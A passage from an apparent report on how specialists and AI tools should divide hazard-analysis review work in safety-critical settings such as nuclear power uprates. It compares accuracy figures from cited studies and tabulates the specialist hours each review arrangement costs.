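This suggests that one specialist should be able to add a concern alone, but dismissing a machine's warning about something that could kill people should require either a second specialist to agree or a written reason that addresses the warning. This rule would slow reviews down if the software produced many false alarms, so it should cover only the most serious warnings.

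For routine questions with clear answers, it may be best to let the AI decide and send only its doubtful cases to people. Jain and colleagues tried this with 1,918 sentences. Overall, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and the majority vote of several people 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Having people decide just those 280 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing them the evidence without the AI's verdict raised it to 91.3%.

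This approach worked because the AI tended to be less confident when it was wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried it on a wider range of questions with GPT-5-mini, whose confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so even sending exactly those questions to people would have raised accuracy to only about 78%. An organisation should check on its own past cases whether its software is less confident when it is wrong. If it isn't, severity and the switching value are better reasons for sending a question to a specialist.

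A second machine is cheap and can help when the two make different mistakes, but it won't help with a blind spot they share. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered quiz questions with two AIs and could choose between their answers. They got 81.7% right, compared with little more than a third when they worked alone. Even a perfect choice of the better AI would have got only about three quarters right.

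Independent review by a specialist is most useful for questions like the hose time, where important evidence may be missing from the documents and a mistake could kill people. The best model in the SAFARI tests matched engineers' risk classes only about half the time, so engineers are probably still better at hazard analysis. That may not last long, because models are improving fast. If a model becomes more reliable than the specialist at judging crew times, the specialist should normally adopt its figure and concentrate on information the model lacks, such as whether the night shift is understaffed.

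### What independence costs in specialist hours

Organisations like the machine-first arrangement because it saves time. In Siddique's example, it cuts a 40-hour analysis to 24 hours. The other figures in this table rest on further assumptions: eight hours to reconcile three specialists' work, four hours to consider the machine's additions, and ten clerical hours in the original 40, of which the machine saves 30%.

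| Arrangement | Specialist hours | Share of hazards found in Siddique's example |
|---|---|---|
| Machine first | 24 | 0.68 |
| Machine for clerical tasks only | 37 | 0.84 |
| Human first | 44 | 0.90 |
| Three specialists and machine, independent | 128 | 0.88 |

Hours are easier to see than missed hazards, so a manager who looks only at the first column will pick the machine-first arrangement and may well cut the time again next year. For a single analysis, human-first seems worth the time, as long as the specialist actually gets the 40 hours. Three independent specialists take nearly three times as many hours, which makes sense only for a few very serious questions.

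Adding a first assessment to a review that is already planned takes much less time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who answered first spent 1 to 1.5 minutes longer on a case that lasted about 10.5 minutes.

In the power uprate example, the specialists had 68 hours left after dealing with every finding. If writing down a first assessment takes fifteen minutes, doing it for all 240 findings that could change a conclusion would take 60 hours and leave only eight for auditing lesser findings. Doing it only for the 80 where a mistake could kill someone would take 20 hours. The remaining 48 hours would be enough to audit 24 lesser findings for two hours each, or for a second specialist to work independently for six hours on each of the eight most serious questions, but not both.

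Seeded errors take more of the reviewers' time than any other control, because a reviewer who doesn't know an error was planted will spend as long on it as on a real one. Giving each of the 17 specialists 20 realistic errors at six hours each would take 2,040 hours, more than the 1,700 available for the whole review. The NRC could instead plant a handful in each review and combine the results over several years. The combined results would show whether its reviewers as a group still catch mistakes, but there would never be enough of them to judge any one reviewer.
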